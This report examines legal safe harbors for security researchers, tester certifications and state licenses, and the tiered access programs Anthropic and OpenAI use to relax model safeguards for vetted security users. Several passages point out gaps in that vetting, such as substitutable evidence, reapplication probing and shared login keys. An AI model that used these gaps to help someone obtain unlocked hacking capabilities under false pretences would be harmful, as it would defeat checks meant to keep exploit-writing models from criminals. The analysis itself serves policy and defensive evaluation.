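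In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its lawyers for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. The department's *9-48.000*, the section of its manual for prosecutors on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lists factors to weigh before bringing a case, such as the sensitivity of the system and the harm to victims. Under the last factor, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was intended to be, good-faith security research.

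The Department borrowed its definition from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, on exceptions to the DMCA. Its elements are fairly strict:

- The person accessed the computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw.
- The person worked in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- The person used the resulting information primarily to make that class of devices or services, or their users, safer.

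The student probably qualifies if she reads one record, stops and reports it. She would be in trouble if she kept a list of door codes, and in worse trouble if she threatened to publish the flaw unless the company paid. The Department of Justice gives extortion as its example of research in bad faith, and it warned when announcing the policy that a claim to be doing research is "not a free pass". Hoping for an advertised bounty is presumably fine, because the word "solely" applies to the purpose of the access, and she would still be accessing the system to test it. An accidental crash would not automatically disqualify her, because the definition refers to how the researcher designed the work to avoid harm.

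The policy also addresses the question about contractual limits that *Van Buren* left open. For cases of exceeding authorized access, the Department generally requires a division built into the computer itself, such as separate user accounts. It will not argue that a person's authorization ended automatically because she broke a contract. So the Department will not treat a bounty hunter as unauthorized merely because she breaks a program rule on a system she may use. But if the company tells her in writing to stop and she understands the message, the Department will treat her as unauthorized from then on. The policy also specifically allows a charge if she opens someone else's account on a service where she may use only her own. The student did something very similar, so without a bounty program she would need the protection for good-faith research.

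Federal prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. To go against the section's written advice, they must first inform the Deputy Attorney General's office and, in some cases, get approval. A prosecutor who misunderstands security research will therefore probably hear from someone who knows the field before filing charges.

The Department's policy states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a defendant cannot have a case thrown out because a prosecutor ignored it. It guides only federal lawyers. A county attorney bringing state charges, like the one who charged the Iowa testers, does not have to follow it, and neither does a company bringing a private claim under the CFAA. The Department can also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

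Even a researcher who meets the definition may be investigated first. Prosecutors need evidence of what she did and intended, which may mean taking her laptop, and the policy lets them act quickly to preserve electronic records. The Department's promise covers only charges, and a student might well find the months before a decision not to charge her nearly as frightening as being charged.

### Laws that protect researchers

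A law can protect researchers whom a company's safe harbor does not cover. Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 amended the country's cybercrime law to protect people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith, even without the owner's permission. The government published it on December 4, 2025, and it took effect on April 3, 2026, according to *New legal framework for cibersecurity*, a guide by the law firm Garrigues. Woolslayer (2025), who works on policy at HackerOne, lists the law's conditions in *A Safer Future for Security Research*. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods and seek no improper financial gain. They must not disrupt systems, alter data, copy more than they need, or use techniques such as phishing, stealing credentials and installing malware. They must report the flaw at once and delete any data within ten days of the fix.

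Accounts differ on who must receive the report. Woolslayer lists the system's owner, the holder of the data and the national cybersecurity authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists the owner or manager and the data protection regulator, and adds that the researcher must keep the findings confidential from everyone else. A cautious researcher would check the decree, or notify both the cybersecurity authority and the data protection regulator.

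If the student lives in Lisbon and the parcel company has no bounty program, the Portuguese exemption could make her test a lawful public service instead of a crime, because she changed one digit, read one record and can report it that afternoon. She could rely on the same protection when testing the outside firm behind the chat window, although that firm never promised her anything. In some respects the exemption allows less than a bounty program can. For example, it excludes phishing, which a company can permit against its own staff.

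Germany has not got that far, though its justice ministry proposed a draft law in November 2024 to protect researchers who report flaws to vendors in good faith. In August 2026 the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German society of computer scientists, was still calling for reform in a white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026). The paper also covers trade secrets and copyright, since a researcher who is not prosecuted can still face a claim under either. The society's notice of the paper, *Zeit zu handeln*, particularly emphasizes better treatment of people who do this work as volunteers.

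In late 2025 Dan Jarvis, Britain's security minister, told a conference that the government might add a defense for legitimate security research to the Computer Misuse Act. As Woolslayer explains the idea, a researcher who found a flaw and reported it responsibly could raise the defense even if her access was unauthorized. This would help someone who knew that she had no consent, whom the Act's knowledge requirement does not protect. But Jarvis described only a possibility, and the value of a defense depends on details such as who has to prove what. By July 2026 senior police officers were pressing for a different change. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reported that the heads of two policing agencies had used the prosecution over a hack of London's transport authority to argue for a new kind of order against cybercrime.

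These differences matter because attacks cross borders easily. If the Lisbon student's parcel company keeps its servers in Frankfurt, German prosecutors may investigate, and a Portuguese exemption would not bind them.

### Why a safe harbor is a poor credential

All of these protections depend on the student's conduct, which somebody has to examine afterward, so she has not yet earned any of them when she begins. Prosecutors look at what she did and why, HackerOne's text refers to her good faith and effort to follow the rules, and the Portuguese law protects her only if she deleted the data in time.

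Suppose that same morning she asks an AI company to relax the filters on its model, and attaches the parcel company's bounty page. The page shows that the parcel company consents to certain attacks by anyone who follows its rules, but it contains nothing about her, so a thief could attach the same page.

A reviewer can check the bug bounty page on the parcel company's own website to see in advance that the tracking site is in scope. The page is better than an authorization letter for this purpose because the reviewer doesn't have to trust a scanned document. It answers much of the question of whether the owner agreed to attacks on this target, but it doesn't establish that the applicant will stay on the tracking site or stop at one record.

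Bug bounty programs operate without knowing who their participants are, and some supporters consider this a strength. A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that whether a program can tell a well-meaning researcher from a criminal is "philosophical or even irrelevant". The witness argued that criminals do not wait for a program to open and gain nothing by joining one, while the program rewards only good deeds.

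This argument is fair for the parcel company, whose website is already on the internet, where thieves can attack it without permission. Inviting strangers to look for flaws adds little risk, and the company pays only after it receives a report. But the AI company gives users something valuable first and learns how they used it later, if at all. A criminal gains nothing by joining a bounty program, but could gain a good deal by posing as a bounty hunter to get a model that writes exploits.

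Bounty hunters can point to a record of their past work. Bounty platforms keep profiles showing how many valid reports a researcher has submitted, and some companies publish the names of people they have thanked. Each accepted report means that an owner examined a finding and judged it real. A long record is hard to fake, and it shows that the person repeatedly found something worth stealing or selling and reported it. Someone who has spent five years building a profile also has something to lose. In these respects, the record is better evidence of character than a contract or letter, which only shows what people agreed to do.

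However, the record includes only the flaws a researcher reported, not any she kept or sold. Many researchers work under pseudonyms, and accounts can be transferred, so a reviewer would have to confirm that the applicant controls the profile and match it to a legal identity. GitHub, for example, shares a researcher's identity with outsiders only if she agrees in writing, so the request would have to come from her. Like any proof about the person, the record also doesn't prove that the owner of the next system she wants to test has consented.

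Uber's payment shows how a bounty record can mislead. Two thieves were recorded as having found a vulnerability and earned a $100,000 reward, under a signed agreement that called their work research. A reviewer who ranked applicants by their largest bounty might have put them near the top. A thief would find it much harder to arrange many modest reports accepted over several years by unrelated companies.

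## What do certifications and state licenses show about a tester?

A tester without years of accepted bounty reports can instead earn a certificate by passing an exam. Clients have long used certificates to choose between testers they don't know, and AI labs now use them too. Anthropic, for example, accepts certain individual certifications, firm accreditations and memberships in security bodies as evidence for its offensive tier. Singapore and Malaysia require a state license to sell penetration tests.

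Suppose a port operator in Singapore hires a six-person firm to test its cargo booking system. The founder finds the clients and signs the contracts, and an employee, Dana, does most of the hacking. Three years ago, a court in another country convicted Dana of selling customer records from a shop where she worked, and she has not told the founder.

### Exams for individual testers

Dana holds the OSCP, a certificate from the training company OffSec and probably the best known in the trade. Its exam imitates a live network with a small number of vulnerable machines. OffSec says candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack them and another 24 hours to submit their documentation. The documentation matters because clients pay for a report they can act on, and some skilled hackers don't write reports well.

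The GPEN comes from GIAC, a certification body linked to the SANS Institute, which sells security courses. CREST, a nonprofit body that began in Britain, awards the Registered Tester title. The three exams measure somewhat different things.

| | OSCP | GPEN | CREST Registered Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the candidate does | Breaks into machines and writes a report | Answers questions about methods and tools, with some practical tasks | Finds and exploits weaknesses in a practice network |
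| Length | Almost 24 hours, plus a day for the report | About three hours | A few hours, after a separate theory exam |
| Expiry | None for the original OSCP; three years for the newer OSCP+ | Four years | Three years |
| Criminal record check | No | No | No |

Exam fees range from several hundred dollars to well over a thousand, and the SANS course that many GPEN candidates take costs several times as much.

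A proctor watches each OSCP candidate remotely, and OffSec refuses to start the exam for anyone who skips the preliminary steps. A reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that the person named on the certificate took the exam. Candidates can still cheat, for instance by using notes from earlier candidates, and they gain more by cheating as employers and AI labs value the certificate more.

OffSec awards the certificate "without prerequisites" to anyone who passes. That is sensible for a skills test, since many good testers have no degree and taught themselves at home. It also means that Dana's conviction could not have kept her out. The exam asks candidates to follow rules, such as limits on automated tools, but following rules for a day while a proctor watches is weak evidence of how someone behaves alone on a client's network. Dana also doesn't have to work out who owns the machines,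 because OffSec built them for candidates to attack.

The certifying bodies publish codes of conduct and can withdraw a certificate for cheating or serious misconduct, but in practice they depend on someone reporting it. Dana's old employer had no reason to write to OffSec, which had never heard of her at the time, and a client she robbed next year might not know which certificates she held. An employer or AI lab should at least check the certificate with the issuer, because a saved PDF will look the same after the issuer withdraws the certificate.

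Skill matters to a client for safety as well as value, because an untrained tester is more likely to crash a system or leave a back door open. It may matter to an AI lab for another reason. A capable model helps a beginner more than it helps someone who can already break into a network in a day, so requiring a certificate keeps out many of the people whose ability to do harm would grow the most. The requirement does little against a criminal group with skilled members, since they can easily pass the exam.

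### Accreditation of testing firms

A client usually buys a test from a company and may not learn which testers will do the work until the contract is signed. Accreditation is meant to make up for this. An outside body examines how the company plans tests, protects client data and supervises its staff, and then lets the company use the body's name.

CREST accredits firms as well as examining individuals. Its members agree to a code of conduct, and clients can complain to CREST, which can discipline the firm. This is an advantage over an individual certificate, because the firm needs the accreditation to win work and its customers know where to complain. If Dana copied the port's cargo records and sold them, the founder could lose his firm's accreditation as well as the client.

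In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre runs a stricter scheme called CHECK for firms that test government systems and critical infrastructure. Its testers need security clearance, and officials check each applicant's criminal record and finances, among other things. Dana's conviction would probably come up. Clearance is one of the few forms of screening in the trade aimed directly at dishonesty, and the government can do it partly because it has access to records that private certifiers lack.

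FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services for federal agencies. It relies on accredited assessors, known as 3PAOs, to examine cloud providers' defenses, including through penetration testing. The accreditation mostly covers competence and independence. For example, an assessor must not have a stake in the provider it is judging. This rule protects the government from overly favorable reports, which are a different risk from theft by a tester.

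All three accreditations describe the firm on the day of the assessment. Testers change jobs often, and a large firm may have hundreds of them, so the client relies on the firm's hiring. The accreditation is evidence that someone has reviewed how the firm is run.

### CREST's module for AI-assisted testing

Accreditors now have to decide how to treat testers who use AI for part of their work. A CREST survey published in March 2026 found that 69% of security providers were using AI in their daily work for clients, and 76% had increased their use over the past year. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CREST added an optional AI module to its penetration testing standard on July 28. Firms that want it must undergo an independent assessment of how they govern AI, both internally and in the tests they sell. Firms that don't apply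 keep their ordinary accreditation.

CREST had already published a set of AI principles and a charter, which more than 100 organizations signed. Signing a charter is an attestation and takes little effort. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that the new accreditation, "unlike voluntary agreements," falls under its existing complaints and discipline process, so CREST can act against a firm that breaks the rules.

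No company held the accreditation at launch. Five weeks later ten did, according to *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026): Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. They are spread across Europe, North America and India, and do not include the world's largest testing companies.

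The speed could mean that these firms already had good controls and only needed an inspection, or that the assessment is not very demanding. Benson wanted to launch quickly, and said that if members had needed a few more months to be accredited, "it would not be as meaningful." The module is too new for a complaint to have tested it in public.

This may still be the most relevant accreditation available to an AI lab, since it concerns how a firm controls the kind of tool the lab is providing. A firm with good AI governance should know which employees can use a model and what client data goes into it. But the port operator would learn little about Dana herself from the accreditation.

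### CVE numbers and FIRST membership

Some organizations have standing in the security world without any testing accreditation. One sign of this standing is the right to assign CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for individual software flaws. Organizations with this right are called CVE Numbering Authorities. Many are software companies that number the flaws in their own products, and each must run a public process for receiving and publishing reports.

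A listing as a CVE numbering authority is easy for a reviewer to check and hard for a thief to get. It shows that the organization handles vulnerabilities openly and has dealt with the people who run the CVE program. It is weaker evidence of hacking skill, because a company that makes accounting software may be very good at numbering its own bugs without employing any penetration testers.

A CVE credit is a line in a public record naming the person or firm that found a flaw. The flaw can be one that took months of skilled work to find in a widely used operating system, or one found in an afternoon in an abandoned website plug-in with forty users. A reviewer who counts credits without reading them will overrate testers who found easy flaws.

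The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is an international association of people who respond to break-ins. A team that wants full membership needs existing members to sponsor it. Membership is therefore one of the few forms of proof in which people who know a team stake their own reputations on it. However, the sponsors are vouching for a team that defends networks, and they may never have seen its members attack one.

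### Singapore's license

Most countries, including the United States and Britain, do not license penetration testers, so anyone may sell tests, subject to ordinary computer crime law. Singapore is the best-documented exception.

Singapore's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* bars anyone from selling or advertising a "licensable" security service without a license. The government began enforcing this part of the Act on April 11, 2022, and gave existing providers until that October to apply, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022). At launch, a license cost 500 Singapore dollars for an individual and 1,000 for a business.

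Singapore requires a license for two services, penetration testing and monitoring a client's network for attacks. The agency chose them because the provider gets deep access to the client's systems. The Act, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, describes penetration testing as searching for weaknesses in another person's computer system and "compromising" its defenses. A firm that only scans for flaws therefore needs no license, but a red team whose work includes penetration testing does. Computer Weekly reported that the agency gave this answer to people who commented on its draft rules.

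Selling tests without a license can bring a fine of up to 50,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. The Act also bars unlicensed providers from suing for their fees. This may matter more day to day, because a client that finds out can keep the report without paying.

#### Who has to be fit and proper

Dishonesty is the main thing the license tries to detect. The licensing officer may refuse anyone who is not "a fit and proper person," and under the *Cybersecurity Act 2018* may consider:

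- convictions, in Singapore or abroad, for offenses involving fraud, dishonesty or moral turpitude
- civil judgments that found fraud, dishonesty or breach of fiduciary duty
- bankruptcy
- a past or present mental disorder
- an earlier license that the officer revoked

The first two are the obvious things to ask about someone who will read other people's files. Bankruptcy has some relevance, since money trouble can tempt a person to steal. A past mental disorder is very weak evidence of whether a person will steal, and a careful officer would give it no weight. The officer can also refuse a license in the public interest or on national security grounds, so a great deal depends on the officer's judgment.

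For a company, the officer looks at the business and at its directors, partners and managers. The founder of Dana's firm therefore has to pass, but Dana does not. The Cybersecurity Services Regulation Office, which runs the scheme, has explained that employees who test on behalf of their employer need no license of their own. If she left to freelance, she would need one, because the rule covers individuals whom clients hire directly, according to the office's *Penetration Testing Service Licence*. Her conviction would then count against her, but the state would be checking her because she runs a business, not because she has access to the port's booking system.

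A regulator that vetted every junior tester would have to keep thousands of files current as people changed jobs, and the founder knows Dana better than an official could. The license conditions therefore require him to take all reasonable steps to see that his employees act with honesty and integrity, follow the law and use client information only for the client's job. A founder who took that seriously would ask for a police certificate before hiring, but the conditions don't specify one.

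A penetration testing license doesn't prove that a company has any testers, because a reseller that passes all the work to someone else still needs one. In August 2026 the license holders included the technology distributor Ingram Micro and the broadband provider MyRepublic, as well as specialist testing firms.

#### Records, inspections and penalties

For each engagement, a licensed firm must record the client's name and address, the name of the person who did the work, the date and the type of service. It must keep the record for at least three years and give it to the licensing officer on request. Knowingly giving the officer a false record can bring a fine of 10,000 Singapore dollars or a year in prison. Since October 31, 2025, the officer has also had the power to enter a licensee's offices at a reasonable time, inspect them and copy documents.

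The licensing officer can revoke a license if the firm lied to get it, breaks a condition, or is no longer fit and proper. For lesser faults the officer can suspend the license for up to six months, censure the firm, or fine it up to 10,000 Singapore dollars for each breach and 50,000 in total. The firm normally gets at least 14 days' notice and a chance to answer before losing its license. A private body like CREST has fewer powers. It can expel a member, but it cannot send an inspector to the office of a firm that has left or have anyone jailed for lying.

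Between applications, however, the state relies heavily on what licensees report about themselves. In February 2026 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore extended licenses to five years (*Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework*, 2026) and gave firms 30 days instead of 14 to report important changes, such as an officer's conviction for fraud. Firms welcomed both changes because they cut paperwork. But a director who was convicted abroad in the first year of a license and didn't report it could stay in charge for another four years if nobody in Singapore found out.

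#### What the license leaves to buyers

The same review added a requirement that licensees certify their own security. By December 31, 2026, they must obtain either the third tier of Singapore's Cyber Trust mark or certification to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The agency rejected SOC 2 Type II, another common audit report, because those audits vary in scope and rigor. Anthropic accepts either ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 Type II as evidence that an in-house red team belongs to an organization with a real security program. The stricter rule makes sense for a regulator that has to treat hundreds of firms alike, but a lab that reads the whole SOC 2 report could reasonably accept it.

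Small firms objected to the cost and asked for another way to qualify, which the agency promised to study. On August 21, 2026, more than 330 businesses held penetration testing licenses, but only about 80 had the mark or an equivalent on record. The others had a little over four months left to get one. Some will probably leave the market. That may be the purpose of a stricter requirement, but it could also drive out a two-person firm that does excellent work.

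Neither the fitness test nor the security mark assesses whether anyone at the firm can hack. The Cybersecurity Services Regulation Office tells buyers to check this themselves by asking whether the firm has CREST accreditation, whether the testers hold certificates such as the OSCP, and what past clients thought of them. So although the state vets providers in detail, it relies on private bodies for proof of skill.

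A license also reflects one government's view of whom to trust. Singapore's licensed testers include Bugcrowd, the local arm of HackerOne, and firms from Thailand, India and Malaysia. They also include the local company of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus maker whose software the US government banned from sale in 2024 as a national security risk. A reviewer in California who accepted every Singapore license would therefore be accepting Kaspersky's.

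### Malaysia

Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024, in force since August 2024, copies much of this design. It requires licenses for the same two services, penetration testing and network monitoring, but its maximum penalty for working without one is much heavier, at ten years in prison. A firm that serves ports in both Malaysia and Singapore now needs two licenses, and several testing firms registered in Malaysia already hold Singapore's.

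The threat of prison will worry established firms more than thieves. Thieves are no more likely to apply for a license than they were to fill in Amazon's old request form. Licensing works on people who want to sell tests openly and who might be careless, incompetent or dishonest with the access they get. They are also the people most likely to apply to an AI lab under their own names, so a license check is more useful to a lab than it may seem.

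### The missing target

Suppose the port's list, like the bus company's, includes an address that belongs to somebody else, in this case a shipping line, and Dana attacks it. She still has her OSCP, and her employer still has its CREST accreditation and Singapore license, because they obtained these long before anyone wrote the list.

Singapore's license comes closest to dealing with this. Its conditions require the firm to obey the Computer Misuse Act, so the founder could lose his license over an unauthorized attack, as well as face a criminal case. But the record that the *Cybersecurity Act 2018* itself requires includes the port's name, not the addresses Dana attacked or any evidence that the port controlled them, though regulations can require further details. An inspector who opened the file on Wednesday would see an ordinary job for an ordinary client. If the shipping line complained,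 the same file would show who carried out the attack, and the police could find Dana that afternoon.

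## What do AI labs require before they unlock hacking capabilities?

Certificates, accreditations and licenses like those at Dana's firm help a port operator choose a tester. AI labs now accept some of the same credentials and add their own requirements for logins, devices and stored data. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) and OpenAI's Daybreak both sort vetted users into access tiers, and higher tiers allow more dangerous work but require more proof.

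AI labs can block a hacking request with a filter that stops it before the model answers, or by training the model to refuse. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which announced OpenAI's current tiers on August 10, describes both. The lower tier removed the filter in front of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but Sol still refused requests such as attacking live systems. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to refuse less and offered it only in the higher tier. On OpenAI's own set of advanced attack requests, GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95%, while Sol in the lower tier completed 2%.

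Anthropic instead offers the same models in every tier and adjusts their safeguards. Both companies warn approved users that they will still run into some blocks.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 6, 2026, the CVP had a single level of access and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic provided Claude Mythos, its strongest line, to a closed partnership called Project Glasswing, which it launched in April with about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June it added 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Members had to meet certain security requirements before they got the model, according to The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026).

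In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand the CVP. Two months later, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and included Mythos in all of them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorized penetration tests and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
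| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls the organization attests to | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login; API keys replaced at least every seven days; company-domain accounts; company-controlled devices; controls on outbound network traffic; background checks | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
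| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

An API key is a long password that lets a program use the model, so criminals who steal one can use the model too. Replacing the key every week limits how long a stolen one works. Phishing-resistant login relies on something like a hardware key, which a fake login page can't copy. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access and will stop accepting long-lived API keys for it.

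Anthropic's software enforces some of these controls. In the Claude Console, the company's site for developers, an administrator switches on a tier for one workspace at a time, and the workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. The software is stricter than the attestation in one respect, since Red Team and Specialized workspaces must turn off API keys altogether. But Console settings can't show whether a company checked its employees' backgrounds.

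The Console also limits the number of users, and every administrator counts toward the limit. If an organization exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under. A testing company with hundreds of employees therefore has to choose who gets the tier, and it may add only people from the team it named in its application.

Anthropic verifies the organization and the person who applies on its behalf. The organization's administrator then adds the other users, and Anthropic's published steps don't require each of them to show a passport. If the founder of Dana's firm applied, Anthropic could approve the firm and he could add Dana the next morning. Singapore's license has the same weakness. Anthropic asks for background checks, but it takes the founder's word that he did them.

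Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as flight software, power grids and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and describe the work that the Red Team tier doesn't let them do. Operating such a system isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators to Defense Access, which makes sense because they mainly need to keep attackers out.

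Some bans hold in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

Most of these bans restrict honest testers little, but the ban on denial-of-service attacks covers some lawful work. Amazon authorizes certain vendors to flood its customers' systems with test traffic, but they can't use the CVP to do it, even with everyone's consent. The ban on stated malicious intent will mostly catch careless criminals, because it depends on the user admitting it.

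### What counts as evidence for Red Team Access

Individuals who want Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe the work, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must give their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires more evidence, and the type of evidence depends on the applicant.

| Applicant | Evidence Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
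| In-house red team | **All of:** proof of the organization's security program; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. **Plus one of:** team members with offensive certifications such as the OSCP, GPEN or CREST Registered Tester; public evidence of the team's work; a redacted internal test report. |
| Testing firm | **One of, in the firm's own name:** accreditation as a tester (CREST, CHECK and FedRAMP 3PAO all count); the right to assign CVE numbers; credit for a recent CVE; full FIRST membership. |
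| Smaller testing firm with none of those | **All of:** business registration at least a year old; public information about its testing services; at least two testers with offensive certifications; a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house red team, without the proof of a security program. |

An in-house team can prove its organization's security program with ISO/IEC 27001 certification, a SOC 2 Type II audit, the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, or a bug bounty program that has been paying researchers for at least a year. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a legal security duty in their sector, but must also show that they are on the sector's register. This evidence shows that the testers work for a substantial organization with a reputation to lose and presumably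 someone to notice if they misbehave, but it provides little information about the testers themselves.

Anthropic's requirements for testing firms are uneven. The small-firm route requires a year in business, two certified testers and a client's paperwork. A three-person firm founded in May 2026 with one OSCP holder would fail the first two requirements in December. But if a public CVE record credited the firm with finding a flaw in a little-used website plug-in, it would match the row for established testing firms, which also accepts CREST accreditation or government-cleared testers under CHECK. On paper, an afternoon's work on an obscure plug-in can therefore replace all three small-firm requirements, though Anthropic warns that matching a row doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer could still ask for more.

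Anthropic asks applicants to link to sources its reviewers can check for themselves, such as a public registry, a certification directory or the issuer's page. A screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These rules work better for a CREST listing than for a redacted report, which may have no public source and may omit the client's name. A client reference is easier to check, provided the reviewer contacts the client independently.

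Only in-house and government teams must confirm that someone authorizes each test in advance. Testing firms don't have to, although they mostly attack other people's systems. This is partly because the tier covers only work on a firm's own systems, and a firm needs separate approval before it uses Claude for clients. The Iowa court administration could have confirmed in good faith that it had authorized the 2019 test, and the county would still have said that it owned the courthouse.

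Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while Anthropic reviews the rest of their request, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Both rules help an honest firm that sent the wrong certificate, but they also let a patient fraudster learn which evidence fails.

### How Daybreak developed

In June 2026, OpenAI described its access program, Trusted Access for Cyber, as the "governance model" for Daybreak, its range of security products. On June 22, *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model built for security work. In August, OpenAI created two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for exploit development, penetration testing and red teaming. By November, OpenAI was also using the name Daybreak for the access program.

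What a tier unlocks depends on the model. The table gives the position that OpenAI published at the end of November.

| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
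| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

OpenAI has thus been moving its newest models behind the harder checks. In August, a Blue user got looser safeguards on Sol, which was OpenAI's current general model at the time. By the end of November, the same approval did not loosen safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. This is reasonable if stronger models can do more harm, but it makes Blue approval less useful with each release unless OpenAI later extends the tier, as it has partly done for GPT-6 Astra.

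After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and the user must then turn it on for a request. This keeps the company's other traffic, including that of employees who don't need hacking capabilities, under ordinary safeguards.

#### The route for individuals

Individuals can apply only for Blue. When OpenAI launched the tiers in August, it offered both Blue and Red to approved individuals. By November it had restricted Red to organizations, with exceptions for some individuals.

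OpenAI requires an applicant to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, and pass an identity check. Before that check, the applicant must turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables password logins and codes sent by email or text message. The account needs two secure ways to sign in, one of which must be a physical key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard for login devices. Existing users had until October 1, 2026 to comply.

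The key has to be one whose secret can't leave the device, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. During registration, the key sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI checks. Two TrustKey models currently fail this check. A user who later switches off Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose approval and must then pass the identity check again and reapply. A user who is locked out can use a recovery key but has to wait 48 hours before finishing the recovery.

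These checks are stricter than anything in a normal testing contract. A criminal who buys a stolen password can't sign in to a vetted researcher's account without the physical key. But anyone can buy a key, and an approved user could hand theirs to a friend, so the key shows only that the person signing in has the device. The identity check connects the account to a real person at the start.

OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and told their owners to reapply. OpenAI has not said on its help page whether anyone had gained access without a proper check.

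#### The route for organizations

An administrator submits the organization's application. OpenAI may ask about the organization, its security capabilities, the work it plans to do and the account it will use. In August, OpenAI ended the application process by checking the identity of the person applying and basic facts about the business.

OpenAI says much less than Anthropic about what it accepts as proof, and its help pages list no certificates or accreditations. It weighs identity and trust checks, the risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." The last factor measures usefulness rather than honesty, and probably favors large security companies over unknown ones. OpenAI also won't explain a failed individual verification, and its support staff can't overturn one. Secrecy makes the checks harder to game, since a fraudster can't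 work through a published list. Anthropic's published requirements are better for a small honest firm, which can see that it needs a second certified tester and get one.

Red organizations must also use single sign-on and enforce multi-factor login, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, a listing in a software directory. OpenAI tells customers that a purchase or commercial agreement doesn't guarantee access.

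#### A further gate for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on November 5, introduced a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. The model first went to a limited number of Red customers, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). Before an organization can use the model, it needs a separate approval and OpenAI verifies its security setup.

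The model accepts requests through OpenAI's API only from internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI uses the list so that a stolen API key won't work from a thief's own computer. Under the NIST guide, clients keep a similar list of their testers' addresses, but for a different purpose.

CyberScoop also reported that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests something high-risk, and that OpenAI watches more closely for rule-breaking by the model. So OpenAI doesn't rely entirely on its initial approval of the organization.

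### The contract behind Daybreak

Organizations also accept a contract, the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum. OpenAI's application form included its full terms in August 2026. By late November the form had become *Request Daybreak Access*, and still required applicants to answer completely and accurately and to be willing to give more information later, including after access begins. OpenAI acknowledged in both versions that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse."

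**Warranties.** In the August text, the customer warrants that everything in its application is true "in all respects" and promises to report material changes. A false answer or an unreported material change is a material breach. The person who signs makes a weaker promise, that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after careful inquiry. So if a manager makes an honest mistake about the company's details, the company is in breach. The signer also vouches for their own authority to sign, like the director in the bus company test, but authority to bind a company is easier to check than authority over somebody's server.

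**Approved uses.** The customer may use the models only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes." OpenAI includes authorized testing in this, so customers may carry out attacks, but only to help the system's owner defend it.

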